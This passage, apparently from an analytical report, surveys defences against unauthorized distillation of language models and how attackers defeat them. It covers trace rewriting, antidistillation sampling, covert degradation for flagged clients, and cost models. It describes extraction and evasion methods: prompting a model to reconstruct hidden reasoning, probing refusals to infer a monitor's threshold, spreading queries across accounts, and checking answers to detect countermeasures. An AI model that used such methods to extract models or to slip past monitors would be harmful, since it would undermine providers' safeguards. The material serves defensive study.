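where P is the probability the student gave to the token that actually came next. Every token counts equally. If a response has 500 tokens of reasoning and a five-token answer, 99% of the terms in the sum come from the reasoning. A provider can therefore send the right answer and still spoil most of what the student imitates.

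### Summaries in place of reasoning

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models give every client a summary of their reasoning along with the full final answer.

To test how much protection this gives, the researchers built approximate reasoning traces from the summaries and answers, and trained small students on them. They began with an open teacher, whose real traces they could see. A student trained on the approximate traces was less accurate than one trained on the real ones. The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and makes its successful attempts more likely. After that, the two students scored essentially the same on the harder maths tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results. For Gemini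 Flash 3.6, the researchers had no full traces to compare with.

In these experiments, distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then trained it to solve them more reliably. An approximate trace can therefore differ from the hidden one, as long as it helps the student occasionally solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

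The students trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tasks were mathematical. A competitor's larger model might respond differently. But many developers already use reinforcement learning after distillation, so a defence that stops working after reinforcement learning is unlikely to stop a well-equipped laboratory.

A provider could withhold more than the reasoning trace, but the final answer often contains reasoning too. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a researcher who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does an attacker who wants to train a model to write proofs. Clients can also ask for the reasoning after they receive an answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

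Some extraction needs no reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, for use as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grade is more like a classifier's label than an essay, and a provider could falsify it for a flagged client in much the same way as a label. The defences described below do not falsify grades.

These methods also assume that the client can see the whole reasoning trace. A company that sends summaries instead would have to apply the methods to those summaries or to the worked solutions in its answers, and the effect on student models could differ.

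### Rewriting a finished trace

A provider can have a second language model rewrite each trace before the client receives it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) look for rewrites that greatly reduce the accuracy of a student model trained on them, with little or no loss in the teacher's accuracy. The rewritten trace also has to keep the correct answer and make sense, since an attacker could easily filter out random words.

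In the simplest version, the instruction to the rewriter states this goal directly. A more effective version searches for a better instruction. One language model proposes several candidates. For each candidate p, the researchers rewrite a set of traces, train small stand-in students (proxies) on them, and calculate the score

f(p) = average over the proxies of (accuracy after original traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

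The language model then receives the earlier instructions with their scores and generates new ones. All of this happens before the service is running, so the provider then only has to apply the highest-scoring instruction to each trace.

Ma and colleagues protected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model itself made by distillation. The student models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. With the best instruction, student accuracy fell below 20% on both GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The largest reduction was 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

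The teacher improved because the rewriter, a much larger model called gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better one to do the rewriting, so it should not expect the same gain, and a weaker rewriter might introduce mistakes. Rewriting also delays the answer and adds the cost of running a second model.

When Ma and colleagues paraphrased the rewritten traces before training, as an attacker might to repair them, the student's accuracy fell further because paraphrasing broke up the structure of the reasoning even more. Giving extra weight to the most informative steps also made the student worse. However, the paraphrasing tool dated from 2021, and a modern language model might do better. Javaheri and colleagues are more pessimistic about defences that hide subtle patterns in text, because rephrasing often removes them.

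The experiments with rewriting covered only supervised fine-tuning. They do not show whether a student could recover through reinforcement learning.

### Choosing tokens that harm a student

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that alters the trace while the model is writing it. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The method raises the probability of tokens that would make a student model trained on the trace worse.

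The provider first takes a proxy student and measures its error on a chosen task, such as a set of maths problems. It calculates the direction in which changing the proxy's parameters would increase that error fastest. It then saves a second copy of the proxy, moved a small step h in that direction. For each possible next token x, it compares the two:

Δ(x) = (log p_worse(x) − log p_proxy(x)) / h

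If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, Δ is positive, and training the proxy on that token should increase its error. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p_teacher(x) / T + λ · Δ(x))

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose T is 1 and the teacher is choosing between three tokens:

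| Next token | Teacher's probability | λ · Δ | Probability with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.600 | 0 | 0.427 |
| "but" | 0.399 | 0.7 | 0.572 |
| "fibre" | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.001 |

The defence makes "but" the most likely token, while "fibre", which makes no sense here, stays unlikely. If λ · Δ were 8 for "fibre", however, the teacher would generate it 68% of the time, so a strong setting can fill a trace with nonsense.

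The saved copy makes this practical because the provider needs only two extra runs of the proxy for each new token, instead of having to calculate a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary.

Savani and colleagues protected the same 7-billion-parameter teacher that Ma and colleagues later used. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the defender did not need to guess the attacker's architecture exactly. The teacher could keep about 70% accuracy while the student ended up worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature also makes traces less useful for distillation, but the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before a student did as badly as it did under the defence.

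Still, a drop to 70% accuracy is substantial. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the same teacher answered 88.76% of the GSM8K problems correctly without a defence. The two experiments may not be exactly comparable, but the difference suggests that customers would lose about one correct answer in five.

Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. Savani and colleagues published example traces at several strengths. At 82% teacher accuracy, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet is readable, although the answer calls her "Stingy Betty". At about 71%, in a trace about a painter's sales, the model repeats the word "fiber" and apologises for being unable to help before solving the problem. At 28%, much of the trace is meaningless fragments in English and Chinese. The last two traces would look broken to any customer who read them, even when the final answer was right.

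Later work tries to fix this. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should measure how fluent and usable the traces are as well as how often the teacher is right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) accounts for the risk of detection and changes only a few influential parts of each trace, so the rest stays coherent.

Antidistillation sampling also did badly when the attacker kept training. Javaheri and colleagues applied it to a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and trained a student with 0.5 billion:

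| Strength of the defence | Relative loss in the teacher's accuracy | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than without the defence | Almost the same as without it |
| Mild | 30% | Worse than without the defence | Almost the same as without it |
| High | 86% | Worse than without the defence | Still worse |

At the low and mild settings, the student also outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the attacker still gained from distillation despite the defence. The high setting did lasting harm, but mainly because the teacher had become very bad. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider would accept even a 10% loss.

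### Retraining the last layer

In *DOGe* (short for defensive output generation), Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) build the defence into the model by retraining only its last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a probability for each token. The service needs no extra calculations for each answer.

Training minimises

L_SFT − λ · (average divergence between the teacher and the proxy students)

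L_SFT is the ordinary training error, and minimising it keeps the teacher's answers accurate. The divergence measures how far the teacher's token probabilities are from the proxies', so increasing it makes the teacher's text harder for a typical student to predict. (Li and colleagues print a plus sign before λ, but minimising that expression would bring the teacher closer to the proxies, the opposite of their stated aim.) A mask applies the divergence term only to reasoning tokens, not to the final answer.

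The retraining took just 100 steps on maths problems from GSM8K. The table shows the reported changes in accuracy for one teacher, again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and two students of about 1 billion parameters:

| Test | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | +1.5% | −12.9% | −22.7% |
| MATH, competition maths | +0.8% | −20.8% | −20.4% |
| ARC, science questions | −2.4% | −18.9% | −31.7% |
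| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | −0.1% | −9.0% | −39.0% |

The students did worse even on subjects that the defensive training had not covered, but the paper is unclear about the baseline. In the description of the method, the baseline is students distilled from the undefended teacher, while in the caption to the results it is students that had no distillation. If the caption is right, distilling from the records left the attacker with a worse model than not distilling at all.

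The strength, λ, is hard to set. Li and colleagues used 0.00003. At 0.00001, the students lost little accuracy, and at 0.0001, the accuracy of both teacher and students fell to near zero. A provider would have to find the narrow range in between for each model it wants to protect.

In a successful example, the altered reasoning was coherent but full of doubts and unnecessary checks. In a failed example, the reasoning mixed languages and made no sense, although the answer was still correct. Li and colleagues call such failures rare.

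Ma and colleagues obtained less favourable results for this defence. In their comparison, both it and antidistillation sampling left the teacher considerably less accurate than rewriting did, and harmed the students less. Rewriting is their own method, so an independent test would be useful. But their results cast doubt on the claim that retraining the last layer barely reduces the teacher's accuracy.

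### Altering text only for suspected distillers

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell US companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the distillers gain less from it. This is one of three actions the agencies want companies to take immediately. In the academic experiments, by contrast, the researchers altered every trace that a defended student trained on. Ma, Savani and Li and their colleagues did not test a service that switches to altered text after an alarm, so the benefits of switching are an inference.

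The main benefit of degrading outputs only for flagged clients would be that most customers keep their normal service. If antidistillation sampling reduces accuracy from 89% to 70%, applying it to everyone would lower average accuracy by 19 percentage points. Applying it only to the 1% of traffic that comes from flagged clients would lower the average by about 0.2 points. Honest clients within that 1% would still lose the full 19 points.

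Rewriting only flagged traffic would also cost the provider less, and only flagged clients would wait longer. Retraining the last layer suits this arrangement too. Li and colleagues note that a provider can easily swap the defensive layer for the ordinary one because the layer is small compared with the whole model. They present this as a convenience for updating the service, but a provider could also swap layers when a client is flagged. It could even store several layers of different strengths and use stronger ones as suspicion grew.

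However, the attacker would keep the clean records he collected before the alarm, and if he used many accounts, most of his records might be clean. The experiments don't show how well a student would do if it were trained on a mixture of clean and altered traces.

Another difficulty is that the damage must survive reinforcement learning. A provider that confines the defence to flagged clients can use a stronger setting, which is more likely to do lasting damage. But in tests by Javaheri and colleagues, the only setting that did lasting damage cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%. An attacker who checked his records would soon notice text that bad, and the agencies say that the accused companies run such checks. A covert response then has little advantage over a refusal. A useful defence would have to survive further training and go unnoticed, and no setting in these tests did both.

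A provider could also alter the final answers, at least in subjects where the attacker cannot test them the way he can test code and maths. The agencies list legal tasks and creative and occupational writing among the abilities that DeepSeek distilled, and a flagged client might not notice a slightly weaker argument or a duller story. But a small loss of quality may do little harm to a student model, particularly if training on the altered answers still improves its writing. The experiments described here did not measure this effect.

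Javaheri and colleagues think that defences which judge a set of related queries are more promising than those which treat every response alike. They found no public evidence that providers ran such a defence in real time, and infer from company reports that this kind of detection mostly happened after the fact. Anthropic's more recent claim that it sometimes bans accounts within two hours suggests this may be changing.

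### What companies say they do

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards in its products, API and models to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". In that statement, Anthropic didn't explain how the safeguards alter an answer or give a figure for their effect on a student model. The concealed intervention that Techzine described in Claude Fable 5 might be an example. Anthropic's later figure of 90 to 99% measures how much data distillers collected, not how well a student model trained on that data would perform.

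Javaheri and colleagues mention one restriction on Fable 5 that reportedly stopped a distiller. The model's safeguards keep it from answering cybersecurity queries, which thwarted a rival that wanted to use those answers to improve its own model's cybersecurity skills. Withholding answers on one dangerous subject is a much blunter measure than subtly altering them, but it has at least been reported to work.

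Google also discussed distillation that month, in its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Javaheri and colleagues confirmed in tests that Google had blocked the recovery of full traces, but they did not examine whether Google sends worse answers to clients it suspects, or whether this has made any student model perform worse.

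No independent evidence shows that covertly altered text has harmed a real competitor's model. The measured losses all come from student models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that the researchers trained themselves. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House official Michael Kratsios's argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and countering distillation. He was making a prediction about future defences to support the government's case against the Chinese companies.

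Such evidence would be hard to collect. A competitor is unlikely to publish its training records, and outsiders cannot tell how good its model would have been with clean data. A model might also be weak because of poor data that the competitor produced itself.

By planting a watermark in the text it alters for flagged clients, a provider could check whether a competitor's model had learned from that text, though not how much harm the alterations had done. Ma and colleagues used their rewriter to plant a secret association between a trigger and a response in 10% of the traces. A student trained on those traces tends to give the response when it meets the trigger. With a student of 8 billion parameters, five test questions were enough to detect the watermark in every trial, with no false alarms. With one student of 3 billion parameters, five questions revealed the watermark in only 55% of trials,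 but 20 questions revealed it in 99%.

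## What each response tells the attacker

An attacker can use the provider's responses to learn about the monitor. If he realises that the provider has flagged an account, he can switch to another before he collects many bad records. He can also work out what triggered the flag and avoid doing it again.

### Measuring the leak

The alarm is a secret with two possible values, flagged or not flagged. The client cannot see it directly, but he sees refusals, prices, delays and answers, and some of these are more common for flagged clients. The strength of an observation o as evidence is the likelihood ratio

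Λ(o) = Pr[o | flagged] / Pr[o | not flagged]

A ratio of 1 means that flagged and unflagged clients see o equally often, so the client learns nothing from seeing o. With each new observation, the client multiplies his odds of being flagged by that observation's ratio. This works as long as the observations are independent once the alarm's value is fixed.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has flagged him, or odds of 1 to 9. On a given day, half of all flagged clients get an error message, but only 1% of unflagged clients do. A flagged client is therefore 50 times as likely to get the message, so if the attacker gets it, his odds become 50 to 9, or about 85%. If he gets it again the next day, the probability rises to 99.6%. A day without the message roughly halves the odds.

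Differential privacy limits the same kind of ratio. If a provider applied it to the alarm with an epsilon of 0.1 per answer, 30 answers could multiply the odds by up to 20. None of the defences described so far sets such a limit for the alarm. Yan and colleagues, for example, designed their privacy budget to protect the model.

Always-on defences apply equally to every client, so they don't reveal whether a client has been flagged. Adaptive Misinformation doesn't reveal this either, because it switches to a second network for unfamiliar pictures regardless of who sent them.

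### How quickly each response gives the alarm away

The table orders the responses by how soon they usually reveal to the client that it has been flagged, starting with the soonest. The order of the last three can change depending on how strong each response is and what the client can check.

| Response | What gives it away | When the client finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The account stops working | At once |
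| Refusal | The request fails | At once |
| Higher price or harder puzzle | The bill or the puzzle | At the next bill or puzzle |
| Cap or weaker model | An unusually low limit, or poorer answers | On reaching the limit or noticing the change |
| Wrong answers | A mistake on a question the client can already answer | At the first clear mistake |
| Added noise | Answers that vary more than usual | After enough answers to measure the variation |
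| Altered reasoning with a correct final answer | Odd text, or a student that learns badly | After reading the text or training on it |

A refusal is slightly weaker evidence of detection than a ban. Ordinary customers also run into safety filters and outages, and a filter may have reacted to a single request without the account being flagged. A cap is evidence only if it is lower than other customers' limits.

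Noise can give the alarm away quickly if unflagged clients get exact answers, because two different replies to the same query are then enough. If everyone gets some noise, the client has to measure how widely the replies vary. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who repeats a query, tests which type of noise the replies contain, and keeps doubling the repetitions until his estimate is precise enough. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation s times the usual one, each fresh reply adds on average

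½ · (s² − 1 − ln s²)

to the logarithm of the flagged client's odds. If the noise has doubled, five replies typically multiply the odds by about 56. If it has grown by only 10%, the same evidence takes around 400 replies. Caching, which stops an attacker from averaging the noise away, also stops him from measuring it by repeating a query.

A graded response can reveal both that a client has been flagged and roughly how high his score is. In the proof-of-work scheme by Dziedzic and colleagues, the client has to know how many zero bits a solution needs, and with their settings each additional zero bit means that his excess privacy cost has risen by about 93 units. An attacker can therefore use the puzzle to estimate his score as it changes. A price based on the extraction status would let him do the same.

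### Checking answers against known ones

Wrong answers reveal the alarm wherever the client already knows the right ones. Suppose a share q of a flagged client's answers is wrong and the client can check m of them. He misses the deception only if all m are right, so his chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − q)^m

| Share of wrong answers | Chance of noticing with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
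|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the honest service never errs on the checked items. Both assumptions can fail.

If the provider chooses which answers to falsify, the errors depend on the inputs. A client who tests Adaptive Misinformation with clear photographs of dogs will get correct breeds, even if many of his photographs of cats are labelled as huskies. *D-ADD*'s account window is much easier to detect, because a flagged account gets random answers even to clear pictures. With ten categories, a random answer is wrong 90% of the time, so two checks will find at least one mistake 99% of the time.

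The second assumption is unrealistic for language models, which make mistakes anyway. If antidistillation sampling cuts a teacher's accuracy from 89% to 70%, for instance, the defended model is only 2.7 times as likely to give a wrong answer as the undefended one, and each right answer is slight evidence that the model is undefended. If an attacker checks ten problems and finds three mistakes, the odds that he is getting defended outputs rise by a factor of 3.6, which is weak evidence. After 50 problems with 15 mistakes, the odds have risen by a factor of about 600.

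QUEEN usually leaves the correct category on top and alters the probabilities, so knowing that a picture shows a beagle does little to help a client detect the change. The attacker would need the classifier's true probabilities, which he could get by sending the same picture from an account that the provider has not flagged.

Attackers apparently do run checks. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" among the tactics of the accused companies. The advisory's summary doesn't cover how the evaluations work or which countermeasures they have caught. The agencies still advise subtly altering the responses sent to these companies, which they say test for such alterations. This may still be worthwhile, but the changes have to be small enough, or hard enough to check, to pass those tests.

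### Doing damage and staying hidden

Reducing the share of wrong answers keeps a response hidden for longer, but it also means that the attacker collects more good records. Suppose he checks a random fraction c of his answers and stops at the first mistake. Each answer is both wrong and checked with probability q · c, so he collects 1/(q · c) records on average before he stops. The number of wrong ones among them is, on average,

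q · 1/(q · c) = 1/c

An attacker who checks 1% of his answers collects about 100 wrong records before he finds one, whatever share q of wrong answers the provider chooses. Those 100 are spread over about 333 records if q is 30%, and over 2,000 if q is 5%. Lowering q therefore doesn't get more wrong records into his training data, but it surrounds them with more correct ones, which probably makes them less harmful.

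This calculation is simplified. An attacker who expects occasional mistakes from an honest service would not stop at the first one, which gives the provider more time. But the provider cannot prevent him from discarding recent records once he becomes suspicious.

The provider can do better by damaging the parts of a response that the attacker checks less, such as the reasoning rather than the final answer. However, the milder alterations of this kind did little lasting harm to student models later trained with reinforcement learning.

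### Refusals as feedback

Research on adversarial examples, which are used in a different attack, shows how much a visible response can reveal about a monitor. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a model misclassify it. An attacker who can only query the model usually finds one by sending many slightly different versions of the same picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argued that remembering past queries gives a defender a new advantage against this method.

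Blacklight, a later defence of this kind, computes a fingerprint of each picture and refuses to classify the picture if its fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one. Its developers reported that no attack succeeded against it.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) then used Blacklight's refusals to evade it. Their method sends queries at different distances from one another, checks which are refused, and settles on the smallest distance at which queries usually get through. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, with columns for how each attack handled refusals.

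| Attack | Stopped at the first refusal | Altered pictures at random, stopped at the first refusal | Tried again after a refusal | Adjusted its queries using refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Square | 0% | 33% | 0% | 93% |
| HSJA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| SurFree | 0% | 1% | 79% | 81% |
| Boundary | 0% | 0% | 7% | 98% |

The comparison with the first column overstates the value of feedback, because the attacks in that column stopped immediately. SurFree succeeded with little more than retrying. Retrying alone did not help NES, HSJA and QEBA, which succeeded only when they used the refusals to choose better queries. The defence did increase the number of queries NES needed, from about 900 to about 1,540.

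A provider could respond by making the monitor stricter. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of ordinary pictures that it wrongly refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attacks detected the change and spread their queries further apart. When Blacklight was combined with a second defence, the attack treated the pair as a single system, and its version of Square still succeeded 95% of the time.

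Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on how many attacks stateful defences can detect, for a broad class of methods of comparing queries. They note that designers usually choose the comparison method and the threshold by hand, based on what has worked in experiments.

The success rates do not carry over to model extraction, because an attacker who wants a clone can send thousands of unrelated pictures, while one who wants an adversarial example has to send similar ones. But an extraction monitor that responds immediately reveals its threshold in the same way. PRADA needed as few as 120 queries to flag an attacker on the digit classifier. If a provider had banned accounts as soon as they were flagged, the attacker could have counted the queries and stopped at 100 on every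 later account.

### Delaying the ban

If the ban comes days after the alarm, the attacker has sent many more queries and cannot easily tell which of them set off the monitor. Video-game companies also delay bans for players who cheat. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, uses a system called Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC). According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a wiki page on Valve's site, the system flags a cheating account immediately but does not tell the player. The ban usually follows a few days to a week later, so that Valve can catch more cheaters before they realise it has detected their software.

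The wiki is weaker evidence than a statement from Valve would be, and Steam Support's page on these bans, *I've been VAC banned*, does not mention the delay. It does confirm that Valve keeps the reason secret, explaining that naming the detected software "would only benefit cheat developers". A provider can withhold the reason without delaying its response. The client still learns that the provider has flagged it, but not which behaviour caused the flag.

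Valve has also banned players in batches. In February 2023, Kotaku reported that the company had banned more than 40,000 accounts on one day for cheating in the game Dota "over the last few weeks". Valve had added data to the game that normal play never reads, so any program that read it was almost certainly a cheat. This time Valve explained its method. Chris Kerr of Game Developer quotes the company as saying that its fight against cheat developers "often takes place in the shadows" but that it wanted to make this case visible as a warning. Publicizing a detection method may discourage other people from cheating, but it gives up the protection of secrecy.

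Delaying a ban does more harm to a model provider than to a game company. A cheater spoils matches while he waits for his ban but gains nothing he can use afterward, whereas a distiller keeps every exchange he has recorded. At the rate of Moonshot's relay, about 1,250 requests an hour, a week's delay would give the attacker another 210,000 exchanges. The provider could send altered answers during that week, but the attacker might check them and discover that he had been flagged. Valve does not always wait. According to the Valve Developer Community, a newer system in Counter-Strike 2 automatically cancels the match when it detects a cheater.

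Delay also postpones the complaints that would reveal a faulty detector. According to the same wiki, more than 12,000 players of another game were banned because Steam had updated a file while the game was running. Valve reversed the bans and gave the players a free game. It is unclear whether a delay made that case worse, but a detector with such a fault would flag more people each day until the first bans went out.

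### Responding at random

A provider can make a response less revealing by also applying it to some unflagged clients. Suppose it interrupts half of its flagged clients. To keep the likelihood ratio at 10, it must also interrupt 5% of unflagged clients. If the service has 100,000 clients and has flagged 1% of them, it interrupts 500 flagged clients and 4,950 unflagged ones. That is a lot of unflagged clients to interrupt, and a ratio of 10 still makes the attacker fairly suspicious.

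The evidence also accumulates if the provider chooses randomly again each day, since two interruptions multiply the odds by 100. Choosing once per account avoids this, but an attacker with 1,000 flagged accounts would still see about 500 interruptions, compared with about 50 for 1,000 ordinary accounts. He would know that the provider had found his network, even if he could not be sure about any one account.

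The provider can instead choose a random threshold for each account. If the thresholds ranged from 100 to 300 queries, an attacker banned after 140 would learn little about the next account's threshold. After enough bans he would learn the range and could stay below 100, but he would then get fewer queries per account than under a fixed threshold of 200. The drawback is that some honest clients get a stricter threshold than others by chance.

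Feng and colleagues suggest that a stateful defence could also randomise its answers, returning random labels or noisy probabilities instead of refusing, so that the attacker gets no clear signal. They did not find this fully convincing. An attacker could analyse the distribution of the answers to tell whether they were random. He could also get a misclassification without altering a picture, by sending the same one twice and receiving a random label the second time. An honest customer who accidentally uploads a photograph twice would get a wrong answer in the same way.

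### Increasing the response gradually

An attacker can easily notice a sudden drop in quality by comparing today's answers with yesterday's. A provider can avoid a sudden drop by slowly increasing the share of wrong answers, but an attacker can still find the mistakes by checking the responses against known correct answers.

Suppose the share of wrong answers rises by three percentage points a week and the attacker checks ten answers each week. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that he has noticed is 26% after the first week, 60% after the second, 85% after the third and 96% after the fourth, when only 12% of the answers are wrong. He has also had several weeks of mostly correct answers, so a slow increase does much less damage early on and adds little secrecy.

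A gradual response makes more sense when the attacker has no known answers to check outputs against and can only look for changes over time. It also gives the provider time to review a doubtful alarm before the response becomes severe.

### Treating linked accounts alike

An attacker with several accounts can look for signs of flagging without knowing any right answers, by sending the same question from two accounts and comparing the replies. If only one account gets a refusal or noisier answers, that is a strong hint that the provider has flagged it.

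The attacker can also learn how the monitor works by comparing accounts. Feng and colleagues describe a simple test in which he repeats a refused query from a second account to see whether the defence keeps a separate history for each account. If it does, he can divide an attack among accounts. The detector from 2019 bans accounts individually, and Feng and colleagues defeated it with an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack, including one for the test.

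If the provider gives the same response to every account it has linked, the attacker sees no difference when comparing them. Blacklight goes further and compares each picture with those from all clients, so opening new accounts does not help the attacker. The disadvantage is that one customer's upload can cause another's to be refused, for example when two honest customers upload the same popular photograph.

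Linking fewer accounts reduces that problem but leaves gaps. Valve's bans can cover every account that shares the cheater's phone number at the time, including accounts that do not own the game, so Steam Support advises people not to share phone numbers. It also says that someone can use the same number on new accounts immediately after a ban, and that each game's developer decides whether to use the feature.

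Identical treatment fails if the attacker has one account that the provider has not linked to the others, perhaps because he bought it from an ordinary customer. He can compare the other accounts' answers with the answers from that one. When the answers from several of his accounts get worse on the same day, he also learns that the provider has linked those accounts and can look for what they have in common.

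## How responses change the attacker's costs and choices

An attacker who discovers that the provider has flagged an account can usually switch to another account or to another company's model. The choice depends largely on how much each option costs per usable record. A simple cost model helps to compare the options, but its prices are invented, so the totals only illustrate how each of the provider's responses changes the attacker's bill.

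### Bans and the price of accounts

Suppose an attacker needs N usable records. He pays c for each query and a for each account, and the provider bans each account after n records. His total cost is

N · (c + a/n)

The table assumes 1,000,000 records at $0.01 a query.

| Records before each ban | Accounts needed | Total at $5 an account | Total at $35 an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
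| 500 | 2,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 | $110,000 | $710,000 |

The attacker spends more on accounts than on queries once n falls below a/c, which is 500 for a $5 account. When n is far above that point, banning accounts sooner adds little to the attacker's total cost. For example, cutting n from 10,000 to 5,000 adds only $500.

The last column shows how much an identity check might add to the attacker's costs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require suspicious users to verify who they are, and bans accounts that fail. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that iris scans for another service, Worldcoin, sold for under $30 on the black market. If passing Anthropic's check cost a similar amount, it would add $30,000 under the slowest ban in the table and $600,000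 under the fastest. Checking identities and banning quickly therefore work much better together than separately.

Bans cost attackers less when replacement accounts are cheap. Qian describes merchants who register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit. At the invented prices, that credit covers 500 queries, so an account bought for $5 recovers its price if it lasts that long. Accounts opened with stolen cards can cost the reseller almost nothing. If the cost per account, a, is zero, the total stays at $10,000 however quickly the provider bans accounts, and the attacker loses only time.

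Bans also give attackers a reason to query more slowly from each account. An attacker who wants his million records within 20 days needs 50,000 a day, which he could get from 5,000 accounts that each send ten queries a day. If the monitor misses these accounts, he pays $35,000, compared with $110,000 for fast accounts that the provider bans after 50 records.

Real campaigns vary widely in how much they extract per account. Anthropic's figures imply that Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory known abroad as Z.ai, averaged about 2,800 extraction exchanges per account over ten days, Xiaomi about 270 over 20 days, and Moonshot's relay about 56. At those rates, a $5 account would add $0.002, $0.019 and $0.09, respectively, to the price of a record. These averages are not true values of n, because some accounts may have stopped before Anthropic banned them.

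### Wrong answers and the price of checking

*DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates defences for language models, includes a form of poisoning in which the service occasionally replaces a response with an incorrect one. If a share w of the answers is wrong and a perfect check costs v per record, each usable record costs

(c + v) / (1 − w)

If half the answers are wrong and checking each one costs $0.02, an attacker who wants a million usable records spends $20,000 on two million queries and $40,000 on checking them, for a total of $60,000, not counting the cost of accounts. Banning accounts after 100 records would cost the attacker the same amount.

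This total depends heavily on the price of checking. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) counts only queries and prompts towards the attacker's budget and treats filtering on his own computers as free. Setting v to zero lowers the total to $20,000 and is a fair approximation for short programs that he can test automatically. If he needed a lawyer to check contracts at $1 each, he would pay just over $2 million.

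Libon and colleagues also separate the number of queries an attacker can send from the number of different prompts he has. Good prompts are expensive to produce at scale, so he may prefer to resend a prompt when the first answer is wrong. If the provider always gives the same wrong answer to that prompt, resending it doesn't help and he has to replace it. Consistent wrong answers therefore cost him more than random ones. Suppose each prompt costs $0.05. A usable record costs $0.11 ($0.05 for the prompt and $0.06 for queries) if each repeat has a fresh chance of being right, and $0.16 if he has to replace the prompt after a wrong answer.

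An attacker who cannot check the records pays only $10,000 for a million of them, but half are wrong, and buying more does not change that share. Scattered errors may partly cancel out during training, but errors in the same direction teach his clone a consistent mistake. He may not discover the damage until he has also paid for the training. When he can check the records, doing so is worth the extra $50,000 if the resulting clone is worth at least that much more to him than one trained on unchecked records.

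An attacker who suspects wrong answers may check for them even if the provider sends none. If he checks every record, he pays $30,000 instead of $10,000, and honest customers lose nothing. US agencies have publicly advised companies to alter responses to suspected distillers, which gives attackers a reason to distrust even providers that don't do it. But an attacker who has questions with known answers can check a small sample first. In the earlier example, 59 checks gave him a 95% chance of noticing that 5% of answers were wrong, and that many checks would cost about $1.20 here. Suspicion becomes expensive only when he can't rely on a sample, for instance because he thinks the provider falsifies answers on just a few subjects.

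Misleading outputs do less harm to attackers who are good at checking and comparing answers. An attacker can compare an answer with a second one from an account that the provider has not linked to the first. The second answer costs $0.01, half the hypothetical price of a check, but comparing is less reliable than checking because two correct pieces of writing can differ.

Bans and wrong answers become more expensive in combination, because every wrong answer uses up part of an account's short life. If accounts last 50 queries and half the answers are wrong, the cost is

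(c + v + a/n) / (1 − w) = (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.10) / 0.5 = $0.26

or $260,000 for a million records, more than the two separate totals added together.

### Failed attempts that lead to a reliable method

Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attempts expensive, but the total cost depends on how many attempts the attacker needs. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger attack.

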